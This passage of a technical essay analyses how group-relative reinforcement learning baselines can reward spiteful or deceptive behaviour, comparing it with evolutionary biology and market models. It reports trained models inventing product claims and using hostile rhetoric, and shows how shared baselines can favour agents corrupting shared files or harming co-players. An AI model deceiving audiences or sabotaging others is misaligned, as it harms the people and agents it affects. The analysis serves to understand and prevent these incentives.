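El and Zou's results were less consistent when they used a second simulated audience, defined by age, income and other demographic details. Averaged over both models and training methods, misleading pitches rose by 18.0% and populist language by 19.3%. Invented figures in speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%.

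The people harmed here are the audience. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned that material. This could deceive a buyer, but the losing pitch was for the same case and lost only the comparison. Some speeches became more hostile, warning of an assault on the Constitution by the "radical progressive left", but they attacked political opponents, not the other speech, which supported the same candidate. El and Zou tested for deception and harmful rhetoric, but not for attacks on the competing message.

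Training could also reward deception without a contest. If a developer rewarded each pitch for the number of units it sold, a pitch that made up an attractive material might sell more, because the audience rewards claims it can't check.

### Rewards for a whole set of answers

A developer can also reward a group of answers for their combined result. A common measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. Rewarding pass@k makes sense when a checker can pick out the correct answer, because extra wrong answers then do little harm.

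Suppose algebra solves 60% of a set of puzzles, drawing a diagram solves the other 40%, and the model can't tell in advance which method will work. A policy that always uses algebra solves 60% of the puzzles with one attempt or two. A policy that uses algebra 60% of the time and a diagram 40% of the time solves only 52% with one attempt, but 76% with two. Training for pass@2 therefore favors the mixture, while training on individual correctness favors always using algebra. Win-rate rewards also favor always using algebra, because it beats a diagram on 60% of the puzzles.

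To see how each sample gets credit, let c₁ and c₂ equal 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward for the pair is 1 if either is correct, which can be written as

c₂ + c₁(1 − c₂).

The first term doesn't depend on sample 1, so it drops out of that sample's expected update, just as a baseline does. This leaves sample 1 with a credit of c₁(1 − c₂), which is 1 only if sample 1 is correct and sample 2 is wrong. The credit measures what sample 1 adds to the pair's reward. Training for pass@2 therefore encourages the model to produce samples that succeed when the other fails, but it gives no incentive to cause a failure, because turning a correct answer into a wrong one can never raise the pair's reward.

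The group's mean matters more here than it does for win rates, because the total credit varies. It is 1 if exactly one answer is correct and 0 if both are. Subtracting the mean of the two credits from sample 1's credit gives

c₁(1 − c₂) − ½[c₁(1 − c₂) + c₂(1 − c₁)] = ½(c₁ − c₂).

Sample 1 would have the same advantage if each answer were rewarded only for being correct. Subtracting the mean has removed the reward for complementing the other answer, so training again favors always using algebra. The theorem by Gao, Shi and colleagues concerns rewards like these, for which subtracting the group's mean can change the goal of training. A program can avoid this by giving both samples the pair's reward and subtracting a baseline estimated from other pairs.

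## When selection on relative success favours harming others

In the training methods covered so far, the policy writes each answer separately, so an answer can't damage the others. Animals, however, meet and fight over food and mates. Biologists and economists have worked out when selection on relative success favours harming others in such populations. Individuals have a reason to harm others when they are compared with their own opponents, but not when they are compared with a very large population.

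### Reinforcement learning as selection

The likeness between training and natural selection is more than a metaphor. Biologists describe the changing makeup of a population with the *replicator equation*. If type i has a share x_i of the population and a fitness f_i, then

dx_i/dt = x_i × (f_i − f̄),

where f̄ is the population's mean fitness. Types with above-average fitness grow and the others shrink. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, write the same equation for a policy. For whole answers, it reads

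dπ(y)/dt = π(y) × (r(y) − r̄).

Kinds of answer replace the types, and their probabilities replace the population shares. The term in brackets is the advantage, with the policy's mean reward r̄ as the baseline.

How closely training follows this equation depends on the algorithm. Suppose each kind of answer has its own logit, a number that sets its probability relative to the others. Natural policy gradient measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities, and with very small steps it follows the replicator equation exactly. The ordinary policy gradient measures a step by how much it changes the logits. This introduces an extra factor of π(y):

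dπ(y)/dt = π(y) × (π(y)A(y) − Σ π(z)²A(z)),

where A is the advantage and the sum runs over every kind of answer z.

The extra factor can matter a lot. Suppose a policy has two correct ways to count the divisors of 360. It usually factorizes the number and occasionally lists every divisor. The last two columns give the growth rate of each kind of answer in proportion to its current probability:

| Kind of answer | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Growth, replicator equation | Growth, ordinary gradient |
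|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, by factorizing | 0.70 | 1 | +0.29 | +0.29 | +0.12 |
| Correct, by listing | 0.01 | 1 | +0.29 | +0.29 | −0.08 |
| Wrong | 0.29 | 0 | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.29 |

Under the ordinary gradient, listing becomes rarer even though it is always correct. Factorizing is common, so its logit rises much faster, and the probabilities must sum to one. Hennes and colleagues removed the extra factor by changing one line of the algorithm. The new version learned faster in two simplified forms of poker and a bidding game. In these games, a bad action can become good as the opponent changes.

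*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern in an analysis of GRPO that groups answers by their method of reasoning. If the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, the wrong methods die out. But the correct method that was most common at the start also displaces the other correct methods. Limiting each step with a KL penalty against the previous policy restores the replicator equation, under which equally good methods keep their relative shares. The paper also likens the randomness of small groups to genetic drift, the chance variation in gene frequencies in a finite population. The size of this randomness is proportional to 1/√G, where G is the number of answers in a group.

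In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first taught a one-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions in one of two competing ways, as "Alice" or as "Bob", with roughly equal probability. Each question was labelled A or B. Alice answered the A questions and refused the B questions, while Bob did the reverse. After reinforcement learning on A questions alone, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the two sets contained the same questions under different labels.

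Alice and Bob competed for probability and Bob lost, but his refusals would have earned nothing on the A questions whatever Alice wrote. Selection favoured Alice without any interaction between the two, as with the two ways of counting divisors.

### Comparison with a large population

Adding interaction is still not enough to produce spite. Suppose individuals in a very large population meet in random pairs, and each starts with 10 points. Peaceful individuals do nothing. Spiteful individuals spend one point to remove three from their opponent, the same rate as in Watson and colleagues' online game. The payoffs are:

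| | Against a spiteful opponent | Against a peaceful opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **Spiteful** | 6 | 9 |
| **Peaceful** | 7 | 10 |

If a share x of the population is spiteful, the average payoff is 9 − 3x for a spiteful individual and 10 − 3x for a peaceful one. Both types meet spiteful opponents equally often, so both lose 3x on average. The spiteful type also loses one more point in every encounter, so it always does worse and dies out. Subtracting the population's mean payoff doesn't help it, because this lowers both payoffs by the same amount.

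Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, show how a different comparison reverses the result. In their model, two individuals meet and the one with the lower fitness may switch to the other's type. The probability of switching is proportional to the difference in fitness. If fitness means a type's average payoff against the whole population, this process gives the standard replicator equation. If it means the payoff from this one contest, the process gives

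dx_i/dt = x_i Σ x_j (a_ij − a_ji),

where a_ij is the payoff to type i against type j and the sum runs over all types j. A type's growth now depends on how much more it earns than its opponents, so reducing an opponent's payoff helps as much as increasing its own.

When a spiteful individual meets a peaceful one in the example, the spiteful one gets 9 points and the peaceful one gets 7, so only the peaceful one can switch. Two individuals of the same type have equal payoffs, so neither switches. The spiteful type therefore takes over, and everyone ends up with 6 points instead of 10. A single spiteful mutant can start this process in a population of any size. Although it harms only a tiny fraction of the population, it spreads because it harms the individuals whose payoffs are compared with its own.

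### Hawks and Doves

Real selection may depend partly on single contests and partly on average success. Morgan and Steiglitz represent this by replacing a_ij − a_ji with a_ij − α a_ji, where the weight α is between 0 and 1. In the example above, the spiteful type gives up 1 unit of its own payoff, so it spreads if 3α > 1, or α > 1/3.

They tested the model on the Hawk-Dove game, in which two animals contest a resource worth V. Two Doves share it, and a Hawk takes it all from a Dove. Two Hawks fight, and each gets (V − C)/2 on average, where C is the payoff lost in the fight. With V = 0.4 and C = 0.6, against a Hawk, another Hawk averages −0.1 and a Dove gets 0, so an individual would earn more as a Dove once Hawks are common enough.

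Morgan and Steiglitz simulated a population of 1,000, starting with between 100 and 900 Hawks. The number of Hawks at the end depended on α. The last column follows from the payoffs:

| Weight on single contests (α) | Hawks at the end | Average payoff per contest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 667 | 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 815 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | −0.1 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | −0.1 |

With α = 0, the population settles at 667 Hawks, where Hawks and Doves earn the same. Above that number, playing Hawk lowers an individual's own expected payoff as well as its opponent's. Even a small weight on single contests pushes the population past this point and reduces the average payoff to almost zero. The Doves disappear once α reaches (C − V)/(C + V), which is 0.2 here. In the all-Hawk population, a single Dove would have the highest payoff, but it would still lose every contest by 0.4.

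Morgan and Steiglitz expect α to be small in nature, where success against the whole population also matters. Their model suggests looking for spite where the outcome of individual contests strongly affects survival, but it doesn't predict how common spite is.

### The weight on harm in a finite population

A small population can have the same effect as pairwise comparison, because an individual's opponents make up a noticeable part of the average. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the concept of an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, one that no rare mutant can displace, to small populations. He found that individuals following a stable strategy act partly to reduce their competitors' payoffs, and do so more strongly in smaller populations.

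Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, builds on Schaffer's approach to find how much harming others counts towards a strategy's success. Suppose N individuals play in separate games of n players each. Everyone except one mutant uses the same strategy, which earns each player v in games without the mutant. The mutant's strategy spreads if it earns more than the average of the other N − 1 individuals. Of these, n − 1 are its co-players and the other N − n play in games it can't affect.

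If the mutant's behavior costs it c and reduces each co-player's payoff by h on average, the condition for it to spread is

v − c > ((n − 1)(v − h) + (N − n)v)/(N − 1).

The v terms cancel, leaving

(n − 1)/(N − 1) × h > c.

The fraction (n − 1)/(N − 1) is the share of the comparison group that the mutant can harm. The table applies the condition to eight individuals, when spending one point removes three from each co-player:

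| Arrangement | n | Weight on harm | Weighted harm | Does it exceed the cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight individuals who never meet | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Four pairs | 2 | 1/7 | 0.43 | No |
| Two games of four | 4 | 3/7 | 1.29 | Yes |
| One game of eight | 8 | 1 | 3 | Yes |

A GRPO group for the divisor question belongs in the first row. Its eight samples are written separately, so none of them can harm another. Biologists expect more harmful behavior in small populations, but only because each individual's victims are a larger part of the comparison. That reason doesn't apply here, and with n = 1 the weight is zero for a group of any size.

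In pairwise contests, n = 2 and the weight is 1/(N − 1). A rare mutant invades under the same condition as in Morgan and Steiglitz's model with α = 1/(N − 1). Their model can produce spite even in a large population because the comparison may include only two individuals. If the number of separate games grows while each game stays the same size, the weight approaches zero.

Ireland gives an example in which a mutant invades despite receiving a negative payoff. Four individuals play in two pairs, and normally each receives 2. The mutant receives −1 and reduces its opponent's payoff to −10. The other three now average (−10 + 2 + 2)/3 = −2, so the mutant is above average, even though it would have received 2 by behaving like everyone else.

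Ireland doubts that this would happen if individuals choose whom to imitate. In a market, which is where he applies the theory, a profitable firm might hesitate to copy a bankrupt rival. He therefore also considers a version in which only mutants with non-negative payoffs can spread. The mutant with −1 then fails, but one that gets 1 while its opponent gets −10 would still spread, so this condition limits harmful behavior without ruling it out.

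Selection can even favor an action that is worse for a player whatever the opponent does. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, describe a game between two players with these payoffs:

| | Opponent chooses A | Opponent chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose A** | 4 | 1 |
| **Choose B** | 2 | 0 |

A always earns more than B, and two players who choose A earn 4 each. If one of them switches to B, that player's payoff falls by two and the opponent's falls by three, which puts the switcher one point ahead. In a population of just these two players, B is the only evolutionarily stable strategy, and both end up earning 0. In a population of four, playing in two pairs, harm to the opponent has a weight of only 1/3. The opponent's loss of three then counts as one, which is less than the two points the switcher loses, so B can't invade a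 population that plays A.

When each player tries to maximize their own payoff minus the other's, the game is zero-sum. This reflects a real conflict, unlike the zero sum in a GRPO group, because each player's choice changes both payoffs.

### Local and global competition

Populations in nature often fall between these extremes, with individuals competing partly against neighbors and partly against distant strangers. Gardner and West (2004), in *Spite and the scale of competition*, argue that local competition favors spite, just as it can remove the advantage of helping relatives. The text of their article also forms a chapter of Gardner's doctoral thesis, *Developments in the theory of social evolution* (2004), which measures fitness as

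own success / (a × local average + (1 − a) × global average),

where a is the share of competition that takes place locally.

Suppose a large population of pairs contains one spiteful individual. It has 9 points, its partner has 7, and everyone else has 10. If competition is entirely global, its fitness is 9/10, which is below average. If competition is entirely local, its fitness is 9/8, which is above average. Its fitness is above average when a, the proportion of competition that is local, is greater than 1/2. This threshold is higher than the 1/3 in Morgan and Steiglitz's model because the local average includes the spiteful individual's own score.

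Some bacteria release toxins that kill other strains of their own species. The toxin is costly to make, and in some species the cell has to burst to release it. Close relatives of the producer are immune. Biologists analyze such cases with *Hamilton's rule*, which predicts that a behavior spreads if RB > C. C is the cost to the actor, B is the benefit to the recipient, and R is their relatedness. Harm means that B is negative, so a costly harmful act can spread only if R is negative too. That happens when the victim is less likely than the average competitor to carry the actor's genes. For toxin producers, Gardner gives

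R = −ak/(1 − ak),

where k is the share of the local group that are the producer's clones. With global competition, a = 0 and R is zero. With entirely local competition and clones making up half the group, R is −1.

*Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (Inglis, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) tested this with a toxin-producing strain and a sensitive one. Each population had six tubes and started with equal numbers of the two strains. The strains shared every tube in some populations and grew in separate tubes in others. For global competition, the researchers pooled all six tubes and picked bacteria at random to start the next round, so fast-growing tubes contributed more. For local competition, they plated each tube separately so that fast-growing tubes had no advantage.

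After five transfers, producers had done better on average under local than under global competition. Mixing the strains had a larger effect than the scale of competition, and in mixed tubes the producers gained under both kinds. Inglis and colleagues had predicted that the scale of competition would matter less when producers were already common, as they were here.

When the strains grew in separate tubes and competed globally, the sensitive strain took over every population. This treatment is the closest to group-relative training with independent samples. The two strains competed for places in the next round but never met, so making the toxin put the producers at a disadvantage without harming the sensitive strain.

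### Spite or selfishness?

Biologists disagree about whether harming others at random in a small population should count as spite. Hamilton's argument for calling it spite relies on how he measured relatedness. If the average relatedness across a whole population of N, including the actor, counts as zero, the actor's relatedness to a random other individual is −1/(N − 1). Apart from the sign, this is the weight that Ireland's formula gives for pairwise contests. In a small enough population, attacking random individuals can satisfy Hamilton's rule even if it lowers the actor's own fitness.

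Patel and colleagues argue that this counts a benefit to the actor as if it came from harming negatively related individuals. Suppose an attack costs the actor one surviving offspring and its victims five. In a population of constant size, other offspring fill the six vacant places. If every member of the population, including the actor, gets an equal share of those places, the actor gets 6/N back:

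| Population size | Places the actor regains | Actor's total gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | +0.20 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.86 | −0.14 |

Hamilton's calculation, −1 + 5/(N − 1), also changes from positive to negative at N = 6, so the two methods agree on when the behavior spreads. But by Patel and colleagues' accounting, the behavior is selfish, because it spreads only when the actor ends up with more surviving offspring. They conclude that true spite requires an actor to direct its harm at individuals less related to it than those who benefit, a requirement random attacks can't meet.

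Patel and colleagues apply the same reasoning to animals that defend larger territories than they need. Earlier modellers classed this as spite because it reduces the owner's fertility and excludes others. Patel and colleagues' version of the model predicts the same territory size, but in it the behaviour evolves because the owner's offspring face less competition. They also discuss Krupp's proposal to classify acts by their immediate effects alone, under which the behaviour would still count as spite.

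Gardner's thesis discusses a similar objection by Boyd, who suggested that much apparent spite under local competition is selfishness because weakening competitors helps the actor. Gardner replies that negative relatedness already includes this benefit when the average competitor is the reference point. West co-wrote both the 2004 article with Gardner and the 2020 paper with Patel. In both works, the ability to recognize kin is important. For example, male fig wasps fight to the death over mates inside a fig. Gardner treats this as possible spite if the males can tell relatives from strangers, while Patel and colleagues call it extreme selfishness if the males can't.

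If reward is the measure of fitness, an act by a model in training is spiteful when it lowers both the model's own reward and a co-player's, even if training makes the act more probable. Morgan and Steiglitz's Hawks are similar, since a Hawk that beats a Dove may lower its own average payoff but gain a copy of itself. Whether or not such behavior is called spiteful, a developer who wants to prevent it has to change the comparison that reinforces it.

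### A tournament that separates rivals from opponents

Caspar Oesterheld proposes one such change in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. Researchers often compare strategies for games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by having people submit programs, playing every program against every other, and ranking them by total score. Paying entrants in proportion to their scores would give them no reason to harm an opponent, but organizers find this impractical, partly because it pays people just for entering. Prestige would also usually still go to the top of the ranking.

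When programs are ranked against each other, one can benefit from another's loss. Suppose a program occasionally has the chance to make its opponent lose 100 points, without losing any itself and without the opponent detecting it. A program judged only by its score would not benefit from doing this, but one judged by its rank would, even if it had to give up a few points of its own.

The strength of this incentive depends on the number of entrants and how close their scores are. With two entrants, the tournament is zero-sum. With 40, taking three points from one opponent lowers the average score of a program's 39 opponents by 3/39, or about 0.08. Rank can be more sensitive than the average, because an opponent that is two points ahead falls behind if it loses three. Oesterheld notes that when only two programs have a realistic chance of winning, a match between them is effectively zero-sum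 if they can recognize each other. He suspects that the problem has been small in most past Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, because those games offer few ways to hurt an opponent without losing many points oneself.

His solution is to split the entrants at random into two groups. Each program plays every program in the other group, but the organizers rank it only against its own group. A program that gives up one point to lower an opponent's score by three now falls one point behind its rivals, and the opponent's loss does not improve its rank.

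Ireland's formula assumes that an individual's comparison group includes all its co-players. If only k of the M others in the comparison group are co-players, the same averaging gives the harm a weight of k/M. Oesterheld's split makes k zero while keeping both the interaction and the ranking. The training method *s³*, described earlier, achieves the same separation by comparing whole teams that never meet. Academic conferences can use a similar rule by not asking researchers to review papers that compete with their own.

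The split makes scores a less reliable measure of how good the programs are, because with 40 entrants each program faces 20 opponents instead of 39. The guarantee depends on keeping matches independent. If programs in B remembered earlier matches, a program in A could provoke them into treating its rivals badly.

If the organizers publish the programs, anyone can run the full tournament and announce a single winner, and entrants who care about that result would again benefit from harming their opponents. Publishing only the overall scores creates a similar problem, because readers can combine the two groups into one ranking. Oesterheld considers publishing only the order within each group, but readers then couldn't tell how close second place was to first.

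## Training several agents in one environment

Oesterheld's tournament ranks a program against a different group from the one it plays against, but in group-relative training the two groups can be the same. If several agents act in one environment and the training program subtracts their mean reward from each agent's own, an agent can raise its advantage by lowering the others' rewards. The update then favors harming the others even when this lowers the agent's own reward, provided their loss is large enough compared with its own. The best-known methods for training language models in games and teams avoid this comparison, although their designers wanted to make training more stable, not to prevent harm.

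### The update when co-players share a group

The following derivation is not a published theorem. It repeats the earlier proof for baselines, but without assuming that the samples are independent.

Suppose the training program compares the rewards of G agents, all run by the same policy, and each environment contains n of them. Let y_i be everything that agent i does during its episode and r_i its reward. With a leave-one-out baseline, agent i contributes

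(r_i − (sum of the other G − 1 rewards)/(G − 1)) × ∇ log π(y_i)

to the update. The average of this expression has three parts:

1. The agent's own reward gives E[r_i ∇ log π(y_i)]. This is the slope of its expected reward when its own behavior changes and its co-players keep the same policy.
2. The rewards of agents in other environments don't depend on y_i, so these terms average to zero, as before.
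3. The reward of each co-player j gives −E[r_j ∇ log π(y_i)]/(G − 1). Agent i's actions can change r_j, so this term generally isn't zero. It is the slope of the co-player's expected reward when agent i's behavior changes, with a minus sign.

Each agent has n − 1 co-players, so its expected update climbs

r_i − (n − 1)/(G − 1) × (average reward of its co-players).

Ireland found the same weight for a mutant in a finite population; here, the group takes the place of the population. As before, including the agent's own reward in the mean shortens the expected update but doesn't change its direction.

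An act that costs the agent c and takes d from one co-player changes the quantity above by −c + d/(G − 1). Training therefore favors the act when

d > c(G − 1).

### Four agents with equal rewards

Suppose four agents work in one environment and each would normally earn a reward of 1. One of them pays 0.1 to reduce another's reward by 0.5. The threshold is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so training should favor the attack. For comparison, the table also shows four agents in separate environments, where one agent behaves the same way and pays the same cost but has nobody to harm:

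| | Harmer | Victim | Each of the other two | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, one environment | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, one environment | +0.05 | −0.35 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Reward, separate environments | 0.9 | 1 (unharmed) | 1 | 0.975 |
| Advantage, separate environments | −0.075 | +0.025 | +0.025 | 0 |

In the shared environment, the update makes attacking more probable and leaving others alone less probable, even though the two bystanders have a higher advantage than the harmer. All four agents share one set of weights, and the victim, whose advantage is negative, also behaved peacefully. The three peaceful agents' advantages therefore add up to −0.05, while the harmer's is +0.05. In separate environments, these signs are reversed.

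Standard GRPO would also divide by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.206 in the shared environment. That would make the harmer's advantage +0.24 and the victim's −1.70, with the same signs as before.

If every agent learns to attack one other and each suffers one attack, they all earn 1 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.4. All the advantages are then zero, so this group provides no signal to stop. If one agent did stop, it would earn 0.5 and its former victim 0.9, while the other two would still earn 0.4. The mean would be 0.55, so the agent that stopped would have an advantage of −0.05, and training would push it back to attacking even though stopping raised its reward from 0.4 to 0.5.

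The policy is attacking copies of itself, and it controls the attackers as well as the victims. To raise the agents' average reward, the update would have to credit each agent with its effect on everyone. The training program can instead use only the agent's own reward, or compare it with the others'. These choices put different weights on each co-player's reward:

| What multiplies the agent's direction | Weight on each co-player's reward | Effect of the attack on this quantity |
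|---|---|---|
| Sum of all four rewards | +1 | −0.6 |
| The agent's own reward | 0 | −0.1 |
| The agent's own reward minus the mean of the other three | −1/3 | +0.067 |

Training an agent only on its own reward can still make it selfish, but gives it no incentive to attack when the attack brings it no reward. Comparing its reward with its co-players' rewards adds that incentive.

### Group size, wide damage and help

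Attacking one co-player is less worthwhile in a larger group, because one victim's reward has a smaller effect on the group mean. For the attack to be worthwhile, the victim must lose more than seven times the reward that the attacker gives up if eight agents share the environment, and more than 63 times if 64 do.

But this protection disappears if the act harms everyone. Suppose an agent gives up c of its own reward to corrupt a shared file, and each co-player loses h. If the whole group works in one environment, the average of the other rewards falls by h, whatever the size of the group, so training favors corrupting the file whenever h is greater than c. Splitting the agents between environments helps in this case. With 64 agents in eight environments of eight, an agent's co-players are only 7 of the 63 other agents in the average, so training favors corrupting the file only if each co-player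 loses more than 9c.

The same comparison discourages agents from helping one another, even when the helper benefits too. Suppose four agents would each receive a reward of 1, but one writes a note in a shared file that adds 0.1 to its own reward and 0.2 to each of the others. The rewards become 1.1, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.2, with a mean of 1.175. The helper's advantage is −0.075, so training makes it less likely to write the note.

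### Two firms in a market

In many environments, harm is a side effect of ordinary actions rather than a separate attack. A market is a good example, because a firm that produces more also lowers the price its rival receives. Suppose two agents run competing firms. The price is 100 minus the total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. A firm that produces q₁ while its rival produces q₂ earns a profit of

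(90 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁.

If both firms produce 30, the price is 40 and each earns 900. If one raises its output to 35, the price falls to 35. That firm now earns 25 × 35 = 875, and its rival earns 25 × 30 = 750. It has lost 25 and cost its rival 150. Whether training favors the increase depends on the comparison group:

- Compared with firms in other markets that still earn 900, the firm is 25 behind.
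- In a group of four firms in two separate markets, the other three average 850, so it is 25 ahead.
- Compared with its rival alone, it is 125 ahead.

To find where training settles, let w be the weight (n − 1)/(G − 1). The firm's update climbs its own profit minus w times its rival's. Producing a little more changes the firm's profit at the rate 90 − 2q₁ − q₂ and its rival's at the rate −q₂. The update is zero when

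90 − 2q₁ − q₂ + w q₂ = 0.

When both firms produce the same amount q, this gives q = 90/(3 − w). The table adds a case in which both firms receive their joint profit as the reward:

| Reward and comparison group | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint profit, compared across markets | 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.5 |
| Own profit, compared with the same seat in separate markets (w = 0) | 30 | 40 | 900 |
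| Own profit, compared with all four firms in two markets (w = 1/3) | 33.75 | 32.5 | 759 |
| Own profit, compared with the rival only (w = 1) | 45 | 10 | 0 |

A "seat" is a position in the environment, such as the first of the two firms. Comparing the same seat across markets excludes a firm's rival from its comparison group.

The last three rows reproduce results from economics. In the second row, each firm maximizes its own profit given its rival's output, which economists call the Cournot–Nash equilibrium. As Ireland recounts, Qin and Stuart (1997) found in *Are Cournot and Bertrand equilibria evolutionary stable strategies?* that Cournot–Nash output is evolutionarily stable in a population with a very large number of separate markets. In a group of 200 firms in 100 two-firm markets, w is only 1/199 and each firm produces 30.05, which is close to the Cournot–Nash output.

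In the last row, the price equals the cost of a unit, which economists call the Walrasian or competitive outcome. *Evolutionary foundations of aggregate-taking behavior* (Possajennikov, 2003) showed that in finite populations it is often evolutionarily stable for players to ignore their own effect on the total. In a market, this means treating the price as fixed. For two equal firms compared only with each other, the reason is that a lower price reduces both firms' profits by the same amount, so it cancels out of the comparison. Only the margin on an extra unit remains, so a firm gains relative to its rival by producing more as long as the price is above the unit cost of 10.

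The third row comes from Ireland's general formula, which connects the two results. In it, the markup of price over cost is the Cournot–Nash markup multiplied by (N − n)/(N − 1), the share of the comparison group that a firm can't affect. The fraction is 2/3 for four firms in two markets and zero for two rivals compared only with each other.

These firms reduce each other's profits, but their customers benefit because the price falls from 55 with a joint reward to 10 when rivals are compared directly. A developer training a trading agent would probably object to a price of 10, because the agent earns nothing, but a market regulator might prefer it to 55.

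### Imitation in experimental markets

Imitation, like selection, can produce these outcomes. Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, studied firms that imitate whichever firm earned the most, and this leads to the competitive outcome when firms imitate their direct rivals. In a model by Karl Schlag, imitation leads to the Cournot–Nash equilibrium instead. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2003), in *Imitation*, traced the difference more to whom each firm observes than to the exact rule for imitating.

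They tested this with 162 people in markets of three firms. Each person chose one of five outputs. Joint profit was highest at an output of 20, the Cournot–Nash output was 30, and the competitive output was 40. The participants didn't know the formula for their profits. Over 60 rounds, they saw their own results and those of other firms, which were their rivals in one treatment, firms with the same role in other markets in another, and both in a third.

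If all three firms produced 30, each earned 900. A firm that switched to 36 earned 864, while its two rivals fell to 720. To the rivals, the switch looked successful, but firms in other markets could see that it had earned less than 900. The average outputs matched this reasoning:

| Other firms whose results people saw | Average output | Average output in simulations of pure imitation with some random choices |
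|---|---|---|
| Same role in other markets | 30.32 | 30.3 |
| Both | 31.71 | 33.63 |
| Rivals in the same market | 32.96 | 37.7 |

The differences between the treatments were statistically significant, although people moved much less toward the competitive output than the simulated firms did. Many of their choices were not imitations, since even when people could see only their rivals' results, they chose an output from the previous round only 66.5% of the time. So the comparison group affected their behavior in the expected direction, but other influences also mattered.

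Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) proved in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that imitation does not always lead to the competitive outcome when firms' costs differ even slightly. But in their experiments, the competitive outcome was still a good prediction.

Learning algorithms can show the same effect. Vriend (2000), in *An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning*, simulated a market using two versions of a genetic algorithm, which keeps and modifies the rules that score best. Firms learn from one another's results in the social version and only from their own in the individual version. *Revisiting Individual Evolutionary Learning in the Cobweb Model* (Arifovic and Maschek, 2006) reports that Vriend's social learners converged to the competitive outcome and his individual learners to the Cournot–Nash equilibrium. Arifovic had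 earlier found that both kinds of learning reached the competitive outcome, so the result seems to depend on how the algorithm works as well as on whose results each firm learns from.

### Games in which the reward pays for harm

Many researchers train language models through *self-play*, in which one model plays both sides of a game. Most of these games are zero-sum, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Each side therefore gains by lowering the other's reward. This incentive comes from the reward itself, so a different baseline doesn't remove it.

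The formula for co-players shows this directly. In a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent's reward is −r_i. In a group of G players, the agent's update climbs

r_i − (1/(G − 1)) × (−r_i) = G/(G − 1) × r_i.

Comparing an agent with its opponent makes the expected update larger without changing its direction. If the group contains both players from every game, its mean reward is always zero, so subtracting it changes nothing.

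Two games in *Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) show the incentive clearly. In *Don't Say It*, each player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word. In *Negotiation*, two players with different private valuations trade five types of resource, and the player with the more valuable inventory at the end wins. Trade could make both players richer, but only their relative wealth determines who wins. If both inventories were worth 20, a player would lose by accepting a trade that raised its own to 25 and its opponent's to 28, but would win by accepting one that reduced its own to 19 and its opponent's to 15.

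Here the game's designer has put the comparison between players into the reward. If each player instead received the value of its own inventory, the game would no longer be zero-sum, and the baseline would determine whether training favored the second trade, in which the agent loses one point and the opponent loses five. With a baseline that excludes the opponent, training would discourage the trade because it lowers the agent's reward. If the program compared only the two traders, training would favor the trade because the agent would come out four points ahead of the opponent.

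### Separate baselines for each role

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game, with one policy playing both sides. They gave each role in each game its own baseline, a running average of the rewards received in that role. They call this role-conditioned advantage estimation.

Their reason was the variance of the update. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so the two roles have different expected rewards. Suppose the first player wins 90% of games and loses the rest. Its average reward is 0.8 and the second player's is −0.8. With one baseline of zero for both roles, every result of 1 or −1 is also the advantage:

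| Role and result | Probability | Advantage with one baseline for both roles | Advantage with a baseline for each role |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player wins | 0.9 | +1 | +0.2 |
| First player loses | 0.1 | −1 | −1.8 |
| Second player wins | 0.1 | +1 | +1.8 |
| Second player loses | 0.9 | −1 | −0.2 |
| **Mean squared advantage** | | **1** | **0.36** |

An upset now causes a larger update than an expected win. SPIRAL's algorithm adds the latest reward to the running average before subtracting that average from the reward. This only shrinks the advantage by a constant factor, as does including a sample's own reward in a group mean.

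Without the separate baselines, training led to what Liu, Yu and colleagues call "thinking collapse". The model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its average score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With separate baselines, its reasoning stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters and its score rose from 40% to 47%. The researchers attribute the collapse to the variance of the gradient.

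Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, also compare players only with others in the same role. Their program plays many games and, for each turn, adds up the rewards from that turn to the end of the game, so a move receives credit only for what follows it. It then subtracts the mean of these totals for the player's role. They argue that a shared baseline is statistically inappropriate for roles with different expected rewards and can hide what players in each role need to learn.

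SPIRAL and MARSHAL use a separate baseline for each role. In a two-player game, the opponent always has the other role, so a player's baseline excludes the opponent in the current game, just as comparing the same seat across markets excludes a firm's rival. If researchers applied these methods to a game that wasn't zero-sum, the baseline would therefore add no incentive to harm the opponent. This might not hold in a game where several players had the same role, because their rewards could enter one another's baseline.

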